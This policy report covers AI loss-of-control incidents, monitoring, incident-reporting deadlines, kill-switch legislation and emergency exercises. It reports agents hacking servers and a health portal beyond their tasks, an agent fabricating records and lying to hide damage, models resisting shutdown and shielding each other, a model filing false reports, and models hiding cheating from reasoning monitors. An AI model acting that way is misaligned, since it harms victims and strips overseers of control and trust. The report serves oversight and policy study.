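- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access or permissions outside the task, which may show up as unexpected network connections.
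- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal, like the agent that ignored the coin once researchers had moved it.
- Drift: gradually losing the effects of safety training.

The institute combines them into a scale that it describes as having five levels, plus a level 0 for normal operation.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, tests or use |
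| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, or two indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

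The levels are hard to apply because the scale doesn't make clear how many of a level's signs have to be present. The coding agent that deleted a company's database in 2025 also made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage, and falsely claimed that the deletion couldn't be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in one case, with concealment and real harm, suggest level 4, but the incident was also isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2.

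Its distinction between tests and use also no longer works well. The Hugging Face breach happened during a controlled test, so on its own it might count as level 1 even though the agents took over real servers. A better criterion would be whether an agent affected anyone outside the test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies today.

The examples show that these behaviours occur, but not that the behaviours predict a loss of control. Researchers can't check directly whether they do, because nobody has yet observed a full loss of control.

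A different set of indicators comes closest to having been validated. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a model needs all three to score high overall. They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases, and counted a case as a failure if the model achieved a harmful aim and a second model monitoring it didn't detect this.

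The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.57 for individual scenarios. The sample had only thirteen models, five of them from the Qwen family. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. This is decent evidence that simple tests can predict how models behave in more elaborate ones, but it doesn't show that they predict real disasters, and it doesn't validate the institute's scale.

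### How well developers watch their own agents

The Medicare breach came from an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised to add to the wider monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach and to review agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

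Other developers made similar promises in the White House Accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), signatories agreed to monitor models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that detection works. Promised coverage of internal agents is now much better than it was in the spring. It is harder to say how much of it works, though METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring should help.

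Anthropic's record is a reason for caution. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that in late September the company discovered that a test model had submitted false visa applications to the US State Department and sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the model submitted one of the visa applications in May and 19 in August. Anthropic therefore missed the earliest one for about four months.

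The number of runs makes monitoring difficult. OpenAI's review of old records covered "billions" of them. Suppose monitoring software raises a false alarm in one run out of 100,000. A billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and one person spending half an hour on each would need more than two years to check them all. If the same runs included 50 real incidents and the software caught them all, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce their work, but the software would miss more incidents.

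#### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, so a monitor may be able to read a plan before the model carries it out. In July, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a monitor reading this could have raised an alarm before they got in.

The method works only if a model puts its real reasons into its written reasoning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether models do this. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning. But Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Monitoring written reasoning is therefore probably more reliable for a long hacking operation than for a simple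 decision.

Training can make monitoring a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI observed this in an experiment.

OpenAI has since said that written reasoning became a less dependable signal in GPT-6 Astra. If such a model writes that it is about to break into a server, a monitor should still take that seriously, but harmless-looking reasoning is now less reassuring. Records of actions don't depend on the model's honesty. A connection to the Medicare portal, for example, appears in the network log whatever the agent writes. Developers have to store those logs where agents can't change them, because in July some agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's servers.

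### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent found a way to run commands on its server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

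This happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events that followed, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| What went wrong | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the breach | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI knew but didn't tell Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
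| An Australian agency had the warning, but the prime minister's office didn't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach during a review it began after its agents' attacks in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have found it much later. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

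Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He was right, because Services Australia could have started looking for the flaw in August without knowing why the agent had exploited it.

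### Deadlines and when they start

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on reporting AI incidents. The main existing and proposed reporting deadlines differ considerably.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
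| California's proposal of November 2026 | 48 hours, or 24 hours for some incidents | At discovery, if it follows SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; under the voluntary Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | For the shortest deadlines in the Code, when the developer learns that its model was involved |
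| Super Intelligence Force | Immediate reporting, but no legal deadline yet | Not set |

If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and each of these rules had covered it, a report would have been due by 27 August under California's existing 15-day deadline, by 17 August under the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, and by 13 August under a 24-hour rule. Any of these deadlines would have fallen at least two weeks before the actual notice. But even the 24-hour rule would have left Australia unaware of the breach for eight weeks, because the reporting period would have started only when OpenAI discovered it.

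SB 53 probably didn't apply to the Hugging Face breach. The law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and California decided that the breach didn't meet its threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers also send their SB 53 reports to a California agency, so a report wouldn't have guaranteed that Australia heard about the breach. A reporting law therefore needs to make developers warn the victim as well as the regulator. The EU's rules might not have helped either, because they exempt research and tests before release.

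California's proposal would expand incident reporting and emergency powers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor Newsom said on 23 November that he had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

The federal position is muddled. In October the Super Intelligence Force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but according to UA.News, the group did not specify penalties or a way to monitor compliance. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority, and MeriTalk (2026) reported that the group was still considering mandatory requirements. One question in its reported charter is whether the law should require developers to disclose security breaches,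 hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

If the reporting deadline is counted from when a developer discovers an incident, developers have a reason not to look too hard. Counting from when the incident happens would be unfair to a company that monitored properly and still missed it. A better rule might count from when reasonable monitoring would have found the incident, though this could lead to long legal disputes over what is reasonable.

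Regulators could also test detection directly by having an agent attempt a harmless, prearranged break-in and timing how long the developer takes to notice. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, seems open to some kind of checks. He said the government wouldn't "just sit around and wait for the companies", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### Objections to wider reporting

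Monitoring can invade privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and a broad duty to report could turn developers into police informers. Privacy is a much weaker objection to monitoring agents in a developer's own training and tests, where the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches began. A law could require thorough monitoring there and set narrower rules for customers' conversations. Internal logs can still contain outsiders' private data, as the stolen Hugging Face files did, so developers would need to limit who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

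Developers may also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. Victims need even less information than regulators do. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, described how the agent had got in and what it had read, but not how the company had trained it. Full confidentiality would stop other organisations from learning about the same danger, so a regulator should at least publish anonymised warnings.

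The risk of too many trivial reports is harder to dismiss. If developers had to report every attempt to bypass a safeguard, a popular chatbot could generate an enormous number of reports. A more sensible rule would require developers to give immediate notice when an agent gets into someone else's system, but only regular totals of users' failed attempts to bypass safeguards.

Filtering incident reports by damage would discard too much. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and the State Department processed none of the false visa applications. But an agent that ignores a refusal from a statistics portal might do the same at a hospital. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses for this reason. NASA's confidential reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots and others, and its analysts look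 for patterns in them.

Governments would have to pay for similar analysts, and for someone to read urgent reports at any hour. OpenAI's warning reached Services Australia at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, then sat in the inbox for a day and a half. A 24-hour reporting deadline for developers would not have shortened that delay.

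## Kill switches

After an official reads an urgent warning, someone still has to stop the system. Politicians usually call the means of doing this a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes many possible switches controlled by different companies, rather than the single button that the politicians' term implies.

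Kill switches are standard in heavy industry. At a refinery, instruments measure conditions such as pressure, and a safety system halts the process when a reading becomes dangerous. AI has no comparable gauge for loss of control, so people have to judge whether to stop a system. The equipment they need to shut down may also belong to several companies.

### Where a system can be stopped

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from chips to networks. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown. This owner may not be the developer. Most levels offer a choice between narrow and broad measures, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Colgan and colleagues, who studied how officials could cut a system's power, name many of the companies that would have to act.

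| Level | Who can act | Narrow measure | Broad measure | Side effects and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect all the chips running a model | Other work on the same chips stops |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the power company from outside | Switch off a few racks | Shut down the building | Unrelated customers lose service; backup power can defeat an outside cut |
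| Model access | Developer or cloud host | Close one account | Withdraw the model for everyone | Legitimate users lose it; an agent may switch to another model |
| Agent software | Whoever runs the agent | Revoke one agent's keys | Halt every agent in a company | The agent may hold keys nobody knows about |
| Network | Internet providers and exchanges | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Ordinary traffic stops; one missed route may be enough for the agent |

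Companies already sell kill switches that work at the level of agent software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It lets a customer stop a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. But a customer can only block credentials it knows about, and in July OpenAI's agents used keys that strangers had left exposed on the internet.

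### Four cases

A criminal who misuses a hosted model is the easiest case because a government has to reach only one company. The developer can close the account, block the criminal's internet address or, as a last resort, withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June.

Cutting off the model may not stop an agent. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says the software around the model, known as the harness, can switch to a model from another company or country. A harness may have only 20 to 30 lines of code. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops. He may be right, but a bank under attack can settle for locking the agent out of the bank's own systems, whichever model the agent is using.

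An agent running on rented computers is harder to stop. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, retrains it for commercial hacking and runs it in someone else's data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins to extort money. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't detect the attacks. The model's developer has no control over the retrained copy. The data-centre operator can switch off the machines, but it has to find out which ones the agent is using and be willing to cut off a paying customer. If it refuses, the authorities need a court order.

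Colgan and colleagues assume that this agent can't quickly move elsewhere. If it can, it may set up on new machines faster than anyone can find it. Many more data centres could run it than could have trained it. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", but his paper on AI that has spread around the world concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably. Shutting down large parts of the internet would disrupt essential services and probably still miss some copies. Vermeer also considers sending a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but he calls this speculative and warns that people could lose control of that AI too.

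Cloud companies and download sites can act only on their own copies of an open-weight model. Only a switch in the chips might reach the other copies. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reports that, in the same year, academics and industry researchers suggested licences that a regulator could revoke remotely. HotHardware notes that such a mechanism would tempt hackers, and that repressive governments could use it against projects they dislike. It also wouldn't work on the many chips that people already own, so it would take years to have much effect.

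An unreleased model in training is technically simple to stop. Its developer controls the machines and can end the training run, usually without losing much work because training software regularly saves the weights. The developer also has to revoke any keys its agents have left behind. OpenAI ended all training and use of its research model within days of discovering the July breach. A government, though, may not know that the model exists.

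### The federal bills

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under it if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS could issue an order after any of these "covered incidents":

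- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

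Each of these counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The order has to be proportionate. DHS could have a company close certain accounts, for example, instead of shutting down the whole system. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and tell users what to expect, as far as it can. DHS would then verify the shutdown, for instance by inspecting the site.

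A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking DHS to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order. That makes sense in an emergency, but it leaves the company offline while DHS reviews its own decision.

Fines under the bill would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. If the order affected a system that earned half of this, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

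#### What the bill would miss

The last item on the list of incidents is very broad, because even an agent that books the wrong flight may be pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in that case, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the official who issues the order.

Other parts of the bill are too narrow. The extortion agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario clearly meets the definition of an incident, but the mid-sized firm running it probably earns far less than $500 million from it. The bill would therefore cover the developer, which can't stop the agent, but probably not the firm or the data-centre operator, which can stop it.

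The bill might also not cover the Hugging Face breach, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, so the involvement of an unreleased model is a smaller problem than it looks.

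The exclusion of tests is a more serious problem. DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, since breaking into another company's servers wasn't part of ExploitGym. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass the test the whole time. The bill says that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which supports DHS's argument, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill would let DHS update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year, but not the definition of an incident. It would be much better for Congress to specify that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test. The Medicare breach is an easier case because that agent was doing research rather than taking a test, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the bill covers its internal agents.

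Even with a better definition, an order would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. The order could still have required OpenAI to preserve evidence and show that it had shut down the agents.

#### Progress in Congress

H.R. 9917 is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have more influence in the next Congress, because House Democrats will have the majority and elected him chair of their caucus in November.

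Other bills would do less or have made less progress. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards and guidance for controlling AI agents. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later the Republican Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* says the Senate proposal would make it easier to shut down AI systems.

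### California's second attempt

California nearly adopted a kill switch law in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The shutdown would have covered training itself, which H.R. 9917 doesn't clearly cover, but not copies outside the developer's control. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after several large AI developers fiercely opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

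The report that Newsom published in November would go further by letting state officials order a shutdown. Developers would first have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The state would step in if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

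UA.News reports that the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

California's trigger has an important advantage over the federal one because the state could act on compelling evidence that an incident is imminent, for example if an auditor found that a model in training had obtained keys to a power company's network. H.R. 9917 requires that an incident has already occurred, though not necessarily any damage. However, it is hard to establish within hours that evidence is compelling and an incident is imminent, so California officials might wait too long or interpret those terms too loosely.

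California Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Federal law could interfere. As introduced, the rival FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's description doesn't mention shutdown orders, but California would probably depend on audits and reports to know when to issue one. A November outline from Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, would instead leave more protective state laws in place.

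### Whether models resist shutdown

A kill switch is less useful if the model can interfere with it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested whether models would do so by having them solve a series of simple maths problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model had enough access to interfere with the shutdown program, and Palisade counted how often it did.

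In the first tests it published, Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown. Two OpenAI models interfered anyway, o3 in 7 out of 100 runs and Codex-mini in 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When Palisade removed the instruction, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributed the models' interference with the shutdown to conflicting instructions, whereas headlines described it as a survival instinct. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so. When the researchers repeated the experiment and made clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared.

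Palisade then ran a larger study with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. In some conditions, models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials. Clearer instructions reduced interference a lot, which supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, but didn't eliminate it in every model. Models also interfered more when told they would never run again, which fits self-preservation better. Oddly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules.

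Experiments in 2026 extended these results to other settings. Palisade had a model control a robot dog and reported that the model interfered with shutdown in 3 out of 10 runs on the real robot. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models, including GPT-5.2, worked to avoid shutdown. The study also found that models protected each other from shutdown. If models do this outside the laboratory, developers shouldn't rely on one model to switch off another.

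These rates don't predict how often a model would resist a real shutdown order. The researchers built situations in which resistance was possible and useful for the task, and some models may have recognised them as tests. The dispute over motives matters less to someone trying to stop an agent than to someone training one, because an agent that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is just as hard to stop as one that wants to survive.

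A kill switch should be somewhere the model can't reach it. The models Palisade tested could interfere with shutdown because the shutdown program ran on a computer they could access. A data-centre technician can cut the power without relying on the model to comply. But this separation can fail, as it did in July when agents gained administrator rights over some of OpenAI's servers. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could also deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down.

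### What false alarms cost

Even a kill switch that always works can do more harm than good if people use it at the wrong time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a real emergency has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given week. A monitoring system detects 90% of emergencies but raises a false alarm in 1% of the weeks without one.

Over 10,000 weeks there would be about 10 emergencies, and the detection system would catch nine. In the other 9,990 weeks it would raise about 100 false alarms. Only nine of the 109 alarms, about 8%, would be real. If officials shut down the AI system after every alarm, they would carry out about 12 shutdowns for each emergency they caught. A shutdown would be worthwhile on average only if the harm it averted in a real emergency was more than about 12 times the harm a shutdown caused.

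| Weekly chance of an emergency | False alarms in quiet weeks | Share of alarms that are real | Harm averted must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 12 times the cost of a shutdown |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 47% | 2.1 times |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% | 112 times |

Better alarms therefore help a great deal, and so do cheaper responses. If a full shutdown costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile only if it would avert more than $12 billion of harm in a real emergency. If slowing the system down costs $50 million and prevents half the harm, it is worthwhile for any emergency that threatens more than about $1.2 billion of harm. Officials could slow the system first and check whether the alarm was real before doing anything more drastic. H.R. 9917 directs DHS to consider graduated measures such as disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

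A shutdown also does more harm when more people rely on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that companies' work could stop overnight, and that using a kill switch too aggressively could itself cause economic harm. ITPro adds that small companies are more likely to depend on a single model. The harm is much smaller for a company that can quickly switch to a different model. However, an AI agent that can switch models is also harder to stop.

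Even when the feared harm is human extinction, officials would need to show that the particular system could plausibly cause it and that a shutdown would prevent it. Someone who fears extinction may find a factor of 12 unimpressive, since the harm would exceed the cost of any shutdown by far more than that. But that comparison alone could justify a shutdown after any alarm, however weak the evidence.

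### Who should be allowed to use the switch

Klaassen and Frazier, in their Lawfare article, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off or when its use is justified. The newer proposals are fairly clear about who may use it. H.R. 9917 names the secretary of homeland security, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. California's plan would give the power to state officials. If both became law, a developer in San Francisco might face state and federal orders at the same time, and it isn't obvious who would settle a disagreement between them.

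Both proposals let officials choose what to shut off, within limits. This is probably unavoidable, since no legislature can list the right measure for every incident in advance. The third question is the hardest because the evidence will often be disputed, as it was over the Fable jailbreak in June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the resulting order "standardless" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

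#### Political abuse

A government could also use a kill switch to punish a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, although it later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. None of this proves that the order was political, but a company that expects such treatment may avoid criticising the government even if the government never issues an order.

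R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use on American developers whenever someone finds a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so a low threshold for using it would give officials an excuse to act against almost any model. Adam Thierer, also at R Street, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power in H.R. 9917 is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion.

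The best reply is that the government has already shut down two models without a kill switch law. A shutdown under a statute with written triggers, a report to Congress and court review would be easier to challenge than one ordered by an export letter. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) complains that the government lacks proportionate remedies and a standard way to evaluate security problems. But the reply works only if the new law replaces improvised shutdowns, and nothing in H.R. 9917 would stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

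A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block dangerous models. He wanted an outside assessment of the risk before any block, and protection against favouritism. An assessment takes time, so it would be hard to require one before an emergency shutdown. A law could instead make a shutdown order lapse after a few days unless independent testers confirmed the danger and a judge extended the order. Officials could then act immediately on weak evidence but would need that confirmation to keep a company offline for longer.

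Thierer also worries that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Any standard could have this effect, but the objection is weaker against a rule that developers must be able to switch off their own systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no existing law guarantees this ability. A developer would want it anyway, and requiring it gives officials much less opportunity for abuse than letting them order a shutdown.

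## Emergency plans and exercises

A power to switch off AI systems is of little use to a government that doesn't know which system to switch off or who should give the order. Response capability means knowing in advance who will detect an incident, who will take charge, which legal powers apply and who will carry out the order. In September 2026, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Australian prime minister's office, which suggests that Australia hadn't decided in advance who would take charge.

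### Where the time goes

The time it takes to stop an AI system is a sum of four parts:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection ends when someone notices a problem. Attribution ends when they know which system is responsible and who runs it. The decision ends with an order, and execution ends when the order takes effect. Two incidents from 2026 give rough values.

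| Stage | Hugging Face attack | Order against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Up to two days; the agents got in on 11 July and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July | Up to two days; Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and officials heard of the jailbreak on 11 June |
| Attribution | About seven days, until 20 July | None needed |
| Decision | Up to five days, including execution; OpenAI had ended all use of its research model by 25 July | About a day, until the letter of 12 June |
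| Execution | Included above | Less than five hours |

Tracing the July break-in to its source took about half of the two weeks between the break-in and the end of the research model. Until that was done, Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its systems, but nobody could stop them where they were operating from.

The June order shows that an order can be decided on and carried out quickly when everyone knows which company runs the model and the company complies. In July, a faster way to find out whose agents were involved would therefore have helped more than a faster kill switch.

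Two cases can't show which stage usually takes longest. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days, so detection was by far its longest stage. Incidents that nobody has traced yet don't appear in the figures, which makes any average too low. The two cases also don't together make one complete government response, because no government ordered anything in July and there was no attacker to identify in June. The June decision may have been unusually easy, since the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months.

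Even if officials had known everything at the start of the July attack, they would have been about nine hours late had they acted only as fast as they did in June. At least 22 hours passed in June between Andy Jassy's call to the White House and the shutdown. The agents in the July attack needed less than 13 hours to get from one foothold to administrator rights over several groups of servers.

Deciding in advance can save time. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too fast. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he prefers considered, step-by-step escalation, because the system can adapt to each measure. But officials may not know at first which case they are facing, and an automatic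 breaker also acts on false alarms.

Officials mostly learn how prepared they are from past failures, or "in the rear view mirror", as Jackson (2008) put it in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*. There have been so few AI incidents to learn from that they need another way to find gaps in their preparedness.

### RAND's study of loss-of-control emergencies

A year before the Hugging Face breach, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments and developers would detect, escalate and contain such incidents. It defines loss of control as any failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

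They found gaps at every stage. Experts don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation. Developers' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, and nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. If a system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices, firewalls and malware detection may not contain it.

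The July breach, which followed two months of warning signs, fits the findings about detection and escalation well.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They recommend that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting, and protect employees who report problems. They also recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, write escalation protocols, and practise them regularly. Governments and developers have since taken some of these steps, including California's reporting law and OpenAI's new rule on pausing runs after serious alarms.

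Governments also need to practise. A drill at OpenAI would test whether its staff send a warning, but it wouldn't reveal delays at the agency receiving it, such as an inbox that is checked only once a day.

### Exercises with officials

RAND has also run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a fictional crisis. Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these exercises, which began in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours, and participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council.

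In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The players' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have been very damaging.

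Players also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can take these steps while it is still investigating, so the delay in attribution does less harm.

The players thought the US government had no adequate plan for such an attack and little ability to shut down the affected machines. They asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly, backup systems for essential services, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, and a line of communication with China set up before a crisis. They disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

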